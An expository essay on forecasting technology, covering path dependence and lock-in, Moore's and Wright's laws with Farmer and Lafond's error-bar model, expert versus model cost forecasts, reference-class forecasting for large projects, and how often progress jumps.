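A forecaster may know that some technology will fill a need without knowing which one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modeled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars arrive before there is any rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose at random at first. Once enough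 of them favor one side, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone else starts driving on that side too.

The model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a numerical version in which buyers who prefer A initially get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and buyers who prefer B get the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everybody. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adoptions, each buyer chooses their favorite, and A's lead goes up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once either technology leads by more than 20, its advantage in numbers outweighs the other group's preference, and everyone buys it from then on.

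With these payoffs, it takes about 440 purchases, on average, for one technology to win. Before the first purchase, the best possible forecast gives A a 50% chance. Once A is ten purchases ahead, its chance is already 74%. Under diminishing returns, chance events average out, and an observer who knows costs and preferences can predict the market shares. Hydroelectric power, for example, has diminishing returns because it gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites.

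Railway gauge is an example of the same process. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because that was the gauge of the coal tramway where he had gained his experience. The rival team for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, and over half the world's routes now use Stephenson's, although many engineers would prefer a broader one. A well-informed forecaster in 1825 could have predicted that neighboring railways would tend to use the same gauge, but a forecast of one world standard would have been wrong, since Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each.

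Nobody can rerun history to see how often Stephenson's gauge would win, but experimenters have tried something similar with music. *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (2015) describes a study in which Matthew Salganik and colleagues varied how much listeners knew about other people's choices. With more social influence, the winning songs differed more from one run to the next, which made them harder to predict beforehand. Yet observers could often tell soon after a run started how it would end, much as in Arthur's model. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which 4,581 people in parallel "worlds" gave opinions on 20 issues, such as robot lawyers and climate engineering. Its designers proposed that small random differences in early opinions can grow into polarization.

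Economists disagree about how many real outcomes were accidents of this kind. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that people with foresight and something to gain will usually steer a market away from a bad choice. For example, a supplier of the better technology can sell at a loss early on and recover the money later. Much of the argument has been about the QWERTY keyboard, which is 2% to 10% worse than the best alternatives according to the more careful estimates. But the dispute is mainly about whether markets settle on inferior technologies, and a forecaster can predict the wrong winner even when both candidates are equally good.

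The history of cars raises a different doubt about whether small, unforeseeable events decide which technology wins. Gasoline, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the United States in 1900, and gasoline dominated a decade later (Taalbi and Nielsen 2021, *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*). Taalbi and Nielsen examined more than 36,000 car models and, as they wrote in Scientific American, found that electric cars were not expensive for their performance. Limited access to electricity held them back. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports their estimate that electric cars might have taken 68% to 79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier. The order of events did matter, but the development of a power grid is not a small event, and someone in 1900 could have counted the homes that had electricity. Arthur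 defined small events as those outside the observer's knowledge, so a better-informed observer faces fewer of them.

### One missing part holds up the whole

An invention that needs several components cannot work until all of them are ready. Suppose a machine needs five components, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2040. The chance that all five will be ready by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten components, it is about 11%. A specialist in any one component would have good reason to expect it by 2040, even though the machine as a whole would probably not be ready.

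The missing part may be one that nobody is watching. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, warns on The Roots of Progress that "any detail, even a minor one" can hold up an invention, because the invention has to be practical as well as possible. He adds in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, on the same site, that an invention also needs a market.

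Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a survey in which Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to examine whether many inventions could have been made earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed engines with enough power for their weight. These appeared around 1880, which made flight feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Most of the inventions in the survey likewise came fairly soon after they became possible, though general anesthesia, the stethoscope and reinforced concrete came very late.

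The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, finds this reassuring, but it is less reassuring for forecasters. Someone in 1880 who had correctly identified the engine as the missing part and forecast an airplane within ten years would have been off by more than ten years. The survey also includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it omits any useful things that people could have built a century ago but still have not thought of. If such things exist, the typical delay is longer than it appears.

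Still, a forecaster can look for the earlier parts on which a technology depends. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton noted thousands of cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries. This suggested that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Seabury Gilfillan, a sociologist who studied the history of the ship, had argued in the 1930s that important inventions grow by "petty accretions" rather than heroic leaps. But *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) notes that Merton thought Gilfillan too deterministic and stressed the role of lucky accidents. Both could be right, since luck may determine who makes a discovery and in which year, but not whether anyone does.

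### A forecast can change what it predicts

Astronomers' predictions have no effect on eclipses. A forecast about technology can affect investment or policy, and so make itself true or false.

Beliefs about which videocassette format would win helped decide the contest between Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, which lasted from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Puffert cites evidence from Michael Cusumano and colleagues that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and concluded that it would win. Arthur also found that expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse. Moore's law was similarly partly a forecast and partly a plan, because chipmakers used it for years as a shared timetable for their research.

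Warnings can work the other way. Suppose a metal has a 60% chance of running short if nobody says anything, and every ten percentage points of probability in a published forecast brings in enough new mining to cut the chance by four points. A forecaster who publishes 60% will have lowered the true chance to 36%. There is an accurate forecast, though. It is the p that satisfies

p = 60% − 0.4p

which is about 43%. Reflexivity of this kind is a nuisance, but someone who understands how the audience will react can correct for it.

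Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to deal with because more than one can be right. If everyone had expected Betamax to win, it might have won. A forecaster could not have learned which belief would take hold by studying the machines, and a prominent forecast could have decided the outcome.

Belief in a forecast does little to overcome technical obstacles. Many people read Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation, and it still failed. Belief matters most when the technology already works and people are choosing what to build or buy. Even then, VHS's success over Betamax has a more ordinary explanation, which Liebowitz and Margolis favor. VHS tapes ran longer, and in the early years a Betamax cassette could not hold a whole football game.

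### From what is possible to what people use

People may not use a machine until decades after it first works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that many predictions are "outrageously wrong" because people jump between different stages of a technology's development. He estimates that the earliest stage alone, from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, takes ten to twenty years.

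Even after a technology has been invented, many things can affect how much people use it. In a 1947 passage that appears in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, the sociologist William Ogburn considered an existing device that received a newspaper by radio and printed it at home. Farmers might want one because their newspapers came late, but only farmers with electricity could use it, ordinary newspapers were cheap, and a farmer might prefer to spend the money on another invention. Ogburn could not say how much people would use the device. He called the delay between an invention and society's adjustment to it "cultural lag", an idea that *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) describes as the first conceptual framework for the study of innovation.

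The delay can be long even when the benefits are large. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking Britain's "silly little bobtailed" coal wagons. Research by Peter Scott, summarized by Puffert, found that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Yet the small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalized the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Many belonged to the mines, and the railways had to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced much of the fleet. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries.

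Technical experts can be good judges of feasibility but poor judges of adoption, mainly because adoption can depend on matters outside their expertise, as the adoption of better wagons depended on property rights. Adoption can still be predicted to some extent. In 1915, anyone who looked at who owned what could have seen most of the obstacles to better wagons, and earlier products offer some guide to how quickly new ones spread. The 1937 committee was right that the cotton picker would displace field workers on a large scale, but wrong that it would do so "soon". Machines took over most of the American harvest only in the 1950s and 1960s.

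### Risk, uncertainty and missing outcomes

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with warehouse fires. Knight used uncertainty for cases too unlike any others for people to work out the odds in either way.

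Anyone who knows the payoffs in Arthur's model faces only risk in a contest between two technologies, because they can calculate the odds, but almost everyone in a real market faces uncertainty. The same distinction applies to estimating a technology's ceiling. *Forecasting* describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and produced tables of the likely error, but the tables help only if the technology follows a logistic curve. If forecasters don't know what shape the slowdown will take, the tables give them false confidence.

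Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because a person can always name the odds at which they would bet. Experience partly supports them. No two countries' nuclear programs are alike, yet Tetlock's specialists were well calibrated about them even 25 years ahead. So people can put useful numbers on Knightian uncertainty, but they cannot check those numbers in advance. For some decisions, a plan that does not depend on them is safer.

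How a forecaster can allow for uncertainty depends on its source. When a technology lacks a known part, or already works but has yet to be adopted, the uncertainty is mostly about dates, and a wider range of years allows for that. When a technology's ceiling is unknown, the forecast needs a wider range of levels the technology might reach. Path dependence and self-fulfilling beliefs can make it unclear which technology will win, but if the candidates are known, a forecaster can divide the probability among them. For discoveries that nobody has imagined, a forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else", but cannot say what it is. Adding thirty years to every date in the 1937 report would have allowed for the cotton picker's delay, but the report would still have omitted the atomic bomb.

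## When does extending a past trend work, and how wide should the error bars be?

A forecaster can often estimate what a technology will cost in ten years without knowing how engineers will make it cheaper. This works best for technologies that people have made for decades and that got cheaper for most of that time. Even then, the range of likely costs is wide. For a fast-improving technology with only a few years of data, the highest likely cost can be more than a thousand times the lowest.

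### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for more than computer chips. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. With a drift of −0.10, a technology gets about 10% cheaper each year. A cost that falls by a steady percentage is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is easy to extend.

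Theodore Wright proposed a different pattern in 1936, after studying the cost of building airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production is the number of units ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, the price fell about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

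The two laws have different implications for policy. If progress depends only on time, solar panels will get cheaper on schedule whatever anyone does. If it depends on production, a government can make them cheaper sooner by paying for more of them.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting later costs from the data up to some past year and then checking the forecasts against the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. More complicated formulas didn't help, and one that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The choice of technology made about ten times as much difference to the errors as the choice of law. Tsai,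 Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that forecasters still have no generally accepted best method.

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws give such similar results. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, a fixed percentage fall in price per doubling of production is also a fixed percentage fall per year. Cumulative production of solar panels grew by 0.318 a year in logarithms (about 37%). Multiplying this by −0.38 gives a drift of −0.121, which matches the drift measured directly from prices.

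Cumulative production usually grows steadily, even when yearly production does not, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly log growth was 0.63 for yearly production and 0.21 for cumulative production. When Lafond and colleagues tested forecasts for 51 technologies, they gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those of Moore's law.

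Moore's law is simpler than Wright's law and nearly as accurate for an ordinary forecast. Only Wright's law helps in deciding whether to subsidize production, but it is less reliable than its close fit suggests. Costs fall as production rises, but this may be partly because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. It is also unclear whose experience should count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the electrolyzers that make hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially, depending on whether one assumes that manufacturers share experience across regions and designs.

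### Two sources of error

One way to extend a trend is to fit a line through all the past costs and continue it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity this way from data up to 2009, when expensive materials had pushed the cost above the line. Their forecast therefore drops sharply in its first year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead. In their model, the logarithm of cost is a random walk with drift:

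log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

A shock is whatever makes one year's progress better or worse than average, such as a new process or a shortage of materials. Shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, which measures how noisy progress is. They are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level and does not tend to catch up. On average, this model forecasts more accurately than a fitted line, especially over short horizons.

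Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in cost and wants to predict the cost h years ahead. The best estimate of the drift is the average of those changes, and the forecast applies that average h times. The forecast can be wrong because of future shocks or because the estimated drift is off.

Over h years, h new shocks affect the cost. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up and contribute hK² to the variance of the forecast error.

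The estimated drift also has an error, because it is an average over m years that each had its own shock. The variance of this error is K²/m. A forecast h years ahead repeats the same error every year, which makes the total error h times as large and its variance h² times as large. This adds h²K²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

variance of the error = K² × A, where A = h + h²/m

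When the forecast horizon is as long as the record, the two parts of the forecast error are equal. Beyond that, misjudging the drift contributes more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. This is a serious problem when extending a short record, such as the few years of data on the length of tasks AI models can complete.

The forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. The 95% range then runs from the central forecast divided by a factor F to the central forecast multiplied by F:

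F = e^(s × K × √A)

Here s comes from the t distribution. It is about 2.03 for 37 yearly changes and 2.78 for five.

### Transistors ten years ahead

The transistor record covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. Its drift is −0.50, so the cost fell by about 39% in a typical year. Its noise is 0.24. The central forecast for ten years ahead is today's cost times e^(−0.50 × 10), a 148-fold fall.

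With all 37 changes, A is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7, and

F = e^(2.03 × 0.24 × √12.7) ≈ 6

So the forecast is a fall of between 26-fold and 840-fold. If the forecaster had data on only five yearly changes, and estimated the same drift and noise from them, A would rise to 10 + 100/5, or 30, and F to about 38. The range would then run from a 4-fold fall to a 5,700-fold fall.

| Forecast horizon | Central forecast | F with 37 yearly changes | F with 5 yearly changes |
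|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6-fold fall | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 12-fold fall | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 years | 148-fold fall | 5.7 | 38 |
| 20 years | 22,000-fold fall | 15 | 780 |

These ranges are too narrow because real shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another, which statisticians call positive autocorrelation. The shocks therefore cancel out less than the simple model assumes, which increases both sources of error. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that 63% of each year's new shock carries over into the next year, which nearly doubles the variance at long horizons. For transistors ten years ahead, F rises from about 6 to about 10 with the long record. With the short record it rises from 38 to roughly 115, although their formula is only approximate for so few years.

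A forecast with a wide range can still be useful. Even at the bottom of the simple model's range for the five-year record, transistors become four times cheaper. Aluminum has a drift of −0.02, noise of 0.08 and a 40-year record. The simple model's 95% range for aluminum ten years ahead is far narrower, at less than a factor of two either side of the central forecast. But it runs from 54% cheaper to 45% more expensive than today, so the forecaster can't be confident that the cost will fall.

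### Thousands of forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond collected records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They hindcast each one from every possible starting year, using only the five yearly changes leading up to that year. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

Errors in forecasting transistors and beer are not directly comparable, so the researchers divided each error by the technology's estimated noise and by √A. If the model is right, the results should follow a single distribution, whatever the technology or horizon. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted with independent shocks, but they matched the predicted distribution well with the 63% carryover.

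That match is partly built in, because they chose 63% to fit these same errors. When they estimated the carryover separately for each technology, the average was only about 25%, and statistical tests rejected that figure. The higher number probably makes up for things the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. Still, a single adjustment could easily have failed to fit 20 horizons at once. A planner should use the wider error bars whatever the reason for them.

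The 8,212 forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear, because forecasts from neighboring years overlap. US milk, with a 79-year record, supplies about a third of them. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by running the same procedure on simulated data, and the pattern held when they gave every technology equal weight. Beyond about eleven years, however, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

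The sample is also far from typical of technology in general. Thirty-nine of the 53 records are for chemicals and metals, and many of those come from a 1972 book, so they stop before the oil shock of 1973.

Faster progress was noisier. A straight line fits the relationship well:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

At the transistor's speed, this gives noise of 0.40. The actual figure was 0.24, so transistors improved unusually steadily. For a typical technology moving that fast, F at ten years would be about 18 instead of 6, even with a 37-year record and independent shocks. They had no firm explanation for the pattern, but suggested that investors may have to accept more risk to get faster improvement.

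The 13 excluded technologies are a bigger limitation. They include crude oil, gasoline, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear power, whose cost rose, with a drift of +0.13. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to judge which technologies were improving, but a forecaster at the time would have seen only the early part. In the 1960s many people expected nuclear power to become cheap. The hindcasts measure the accuracy of trend forecasts for technologies that did go on to improve, and a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't yet know whether it is one of them.

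They also used the model to forecast future solar panel costs. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If they had treated the shocks as independent, they would have estimated about 1% from the same data.

### Experts against models on energy costs

Energy costs allow a fairer comparison of trends with experts than Mullins's study, which drew nearly all its expert forecasts from one report. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' past probabilistic cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same with forecasts they generated using Moore's and Wright's laws, also starting from past years.

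The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', which suggests that the experts were still too confident.

But the models and the experts both underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the misses are closer to one surprise than to six independent ones. A planner relying on cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries should expect the forecasts for all three to be wrong in the same direction. In CMCC's press release, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the team cautions that the study covers one period and a set of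 related technologies.

Other energy forecasts have erred in the same direction. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), by Rupert Way and colleagues, examined large models of energy and climate policy. In projections from 2010 to 2020, the modelers assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Many modelers had also set a minimum cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

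Batteries for electric trucks are a more recent case. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), more than a thousand expert forecasts pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The paper's own forecast for 2050 is $27, from a learning curve in which each doubling of production cuts the price by 28%. At that rate, the price would fall from $100 to $27 in four doublings, or about six years if production keeps growing at the recent 60% a year. The 2050 figure must therefore depend on growth slowing down or on some limit to how far the price can fall. Wright's law only converts a forecast of production into a forecast of cost, so forecasters still have to predict production separately.

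Experts may be more useful if they rate a technology's characteristics, which they can do even when it is too new to have a cost record to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. Researchers then assign it the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The test covered only three technologies, all of which were already successful.

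Very uncertain cost forecasts can still support a decision. Way and colleagues estimated that if the world moves quickly to clean energy, solar power could cost anywhere from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They still concluded that such a transition would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels, even before counting climate benefits.

### When a cost trend misleads

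A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produced a trend. The cost of building coal power plants fell for decades until about 1980, then began to rise. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) reports that space launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, but that a statistical test shows a break around 2010, after which costs fell faster with each doubling of cumulative production.

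Breaks make it hard to decide how much of the past to use. A longer record gives a better estimate of the drift, unless the early years followed a different process. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record from four yearly changes to sixteen. That is a good reason to use all the data unless there is strong evidence of a break. Their hindcasts included technologies that had breaks, so the wider error bars already allow for breaks of ordinary size and frequency.

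When there is evidence of a break, the forecaster has to choose a starting year. In the central scenario of *From Sputnik to Starship*, payload sent to orbit keeps growing at its 2010–2025 average of 13.3% a year, and the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The study also gives a faster and a slower scenario, based on average growth over ten years and over thirty, and no formula can determine which scenario is right.

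A trend can also mislead when the unit it measures changes. The price of a television has been recorded since the 1950s, but it misses most of the improvement in televisions since then. A transistor on a modern chip likewise differs from the separate component that engineers once soldered into a radio. Even kilowatt-hours differ in value, since one from a solar panel at noon is worth less to a hospital than one available at any time. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for such changes, but it would have taken too much work, and leaving out every doubtful case would have left them with very little data.

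The cost of one part can fall much faster than the cost of the whole. Solar panels have become cheaper faster than the wiring, frames and labor needed to install them, so the panel trend overstates how fast solar electricity gets cheaper. In coal power, fuel was about 40% of the total cost, and its cost has shown no long-run trend for 150 years. Even if everything except fuel had become free, electricity from coal would have become only 60% cheaper. Separating a cost into its parts can reveal a limit like this long before it shows in the overall trend. Shortages of materials and physical limits on efficiency can also stop a learning curve (Gambhir, 2021).

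### Forecasting use as well as cost

These cost forecasts don't predict how many people will use the technology. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, which put it at 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That was much too high. Solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. They had warned that the extrapolation lacked good error estimates and that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Production growth can slow because the market fills up, while costs can keep falling by the same percentage for a very long time.

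The same Oxford group has since forecast use directly. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Most earlier forecasters fitted a symmetrical S-curve such as the logistic. Wagenvoort's earlier thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), had shown that standard fitting methods can put the ceiling too low even when 30% of the curve is visible. The new method fits an asymmetrical curve and uses data from the other technologies to help estimate its shape. In hindcasts, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead, with use at only 5% of its eventual level.

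The hindcast results are impressive, but all 120 technologies eventually matured. The hindcasts therefore can't show how often a technology that seems to be at 5% of its final level has in fact almost stopped growing. INET Oxford, the group's institute, is now collecting similar data on how AI spreads and improves, but nobody yet knows how far along the curve AI is.

For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year, roughly equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today. Their 90% range is 18 to 290. The earlier forecast in the thesis had a similar median, about 80, but a wider range of 13 to 470.

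## How does one choose past cases to learn a base rate from?

A forecaster who has no past trend to extend can ask what happened in similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team included teachers, students and a curriculum expert, Seymour Fox. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

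The team carried on anyway. The textbook took another eight years and was never used in a classroom. Fox already knew about the other teams when he guessed about two years, like everyone else. The members had reasoned from their plan and the chapters they had already written, so they did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic trouble that followed. Kahneman warns that the outside view's accuracy in this case was "surely a fluke" and is no evidence for the method. But even Fox's rough memory of other teams showed that two years was far too short.

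### Flyvbjerg's method for large projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned Kahneman's idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. For the cost of a new British road, it works like this:

1. Choose a class of similar, completed projects. It must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. Flyvbjerg used 172 road projects.
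2. Work out the distribution of outcomes. Half of the roads cost at least 15% more than the estimate, and a fifth cost at least 32% more.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. If engineers estimate £100 million, a budget of £115 million gives an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million gives an 80% chance.

The percentage that planners add to the estimate is called an uplift, and it varies a lot between classes:

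| Accepted risk of going over budget | Roads | Bridges and tunnels | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 55% | 57% |

The procedure assumes that the new project will do about as well as the old ones, without trying to predict what will go wrong. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises planners to depart from that assumption only on strong evidence, because adjustments can bring the original bias back.

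A longer version, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), keeps the planner's own estimate but pulls it towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between planners' past estimates and the outcomes. Suppose roads run 20% over on average, a team expects no overrun, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 20% + 0.3 × (0% − 20%), or a 14% overrun. If past estimates were unrelated to outcomes, r would be zero and the team should use the class average.

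### Tests on real projects

Britain began requiring the method for large transport projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 projects approved after that date with an earlier Treasury study of 50. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Some of this fall is arithmetic, since a larger budget is harder to exceed. Most of the 39 projects were roads, and adding 15% to a budget would by itself reduce a 38% overrun to 20%. One possible explanation for the rest is that the earlier study covered many kinds of public project, not just transport.

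Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had simulated each project's risks on a computer. The British budgets were meant to be enough half the time and were enough 62% of the time. The American budgets were meant to be enough 70% of the time but were enough only 53% of the time. With so few projects, luck could explain the British surplus, but probably not the American shortfall. The median British project came in 5% under budget, but the uplifts did not prevent large overruns, and the worst project went 176% over. Park counted only completed projects.

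Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies and found mostly favorable results. Iceland's road agency, however, had little to gain because its forecasts were already fairly accurate. For 57 hydropower projects with World Bank finance, the method would have stopped some that lost money but also some that were worth building, because an uplift raises the estimated cost of every project in a class. It would not have improved the overall economic result. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, a case study of a Danish railway-signaling program, concludes that the method did not make cost estimates more accurate. That study covers only one program, though, while several others cover dozens or hundreds of projects.

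How closely the past cases match the one being forecast matters a great deal. Matching on more properties makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which properties make projects similar, then tested the answers on 52 real projects. Matching on one property improved forecasts of duration by 2.2 percentage points. Matching on five improved them by 6.9 points, but adding a sixth reduced the gain slightly, to 6.6.

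### One case belongs to many classes

Any single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a motorway that runs mostly through a tunnel is both a road and a tunnel. If its estimated cost is £100 million, then to have an 80% chance of staying within budget it needs £132 million if it is classed as a road and £155 million if it is classed as a tunnel.

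The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This helps when one class lies inside another, but the planner could narrow "tunnels" to motorway tunnels, tunnels under rivers or tunnels by the same contractor, and none of these contains the others. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem remains even for people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, since they must still decide which facts about the case to consider. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers is therefore in a much better position than someone forecasting AGI, which will arrive at most once.

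Forecasters have compared AI with very different things. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures, and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used classes like these to set a starting probability for AGI. Four common choices lead to different expectations:

| Class | Past cases | What to expect from AI |
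|---|---|---|
| Software products | Frequent new versions, but large projects often late and over budget | Steady improvement, with the most ambitious systems later than promised |
| General-purpose technologies | Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained most in the 1920s | Large economic effects, perhaps decades after the technology works |
| Long-sought scientific goals | People tried to fly for centuries; researchers have pursued fusion power since the 1950s without a commercial plant | A low chance of success in any one year, and no reliable date |
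| Economic revolutions | Agriculture and industry, both followed by much faster growth | A very rare event with enormous effects |

These expectations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different questions. Software projects are evidence about delays, electricity about the gap between a working technology and its economic effects, and the scientific goals about whether anyone will build AGI at all. A forecaster who first writes down the exact question can drop several reference classes.

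Even within a single class of past cases, different ways of counting can give conflicting base rates. Two economic revolutions in about 10,000 years imply a 0.6% chance of one in any thirty-year period. But the world has produced far more since 1800 than in all the earlier millennia together, so counting revolutions per unit of output would suggest that the next one is long overdue. Two cases are too few to show which way of counting is better.

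### How often does progress jump?

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI might suddenly leap ahead could start with how often other technologies have done so. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept updating until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump in years of ordinary progress:

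size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last record

If a record of 600 has been growing by 2 a year and reaches 800 five years later, the jump is 200 ÷ 2 − 5, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

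*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that produced jumps that were both large and robust. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one such jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The other events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile.

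The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or about 1% per decade. Pooling the years of all the trends lowers the estimate to about 0.02% per year, because a few records go back thousands of years and have very sparse early data.

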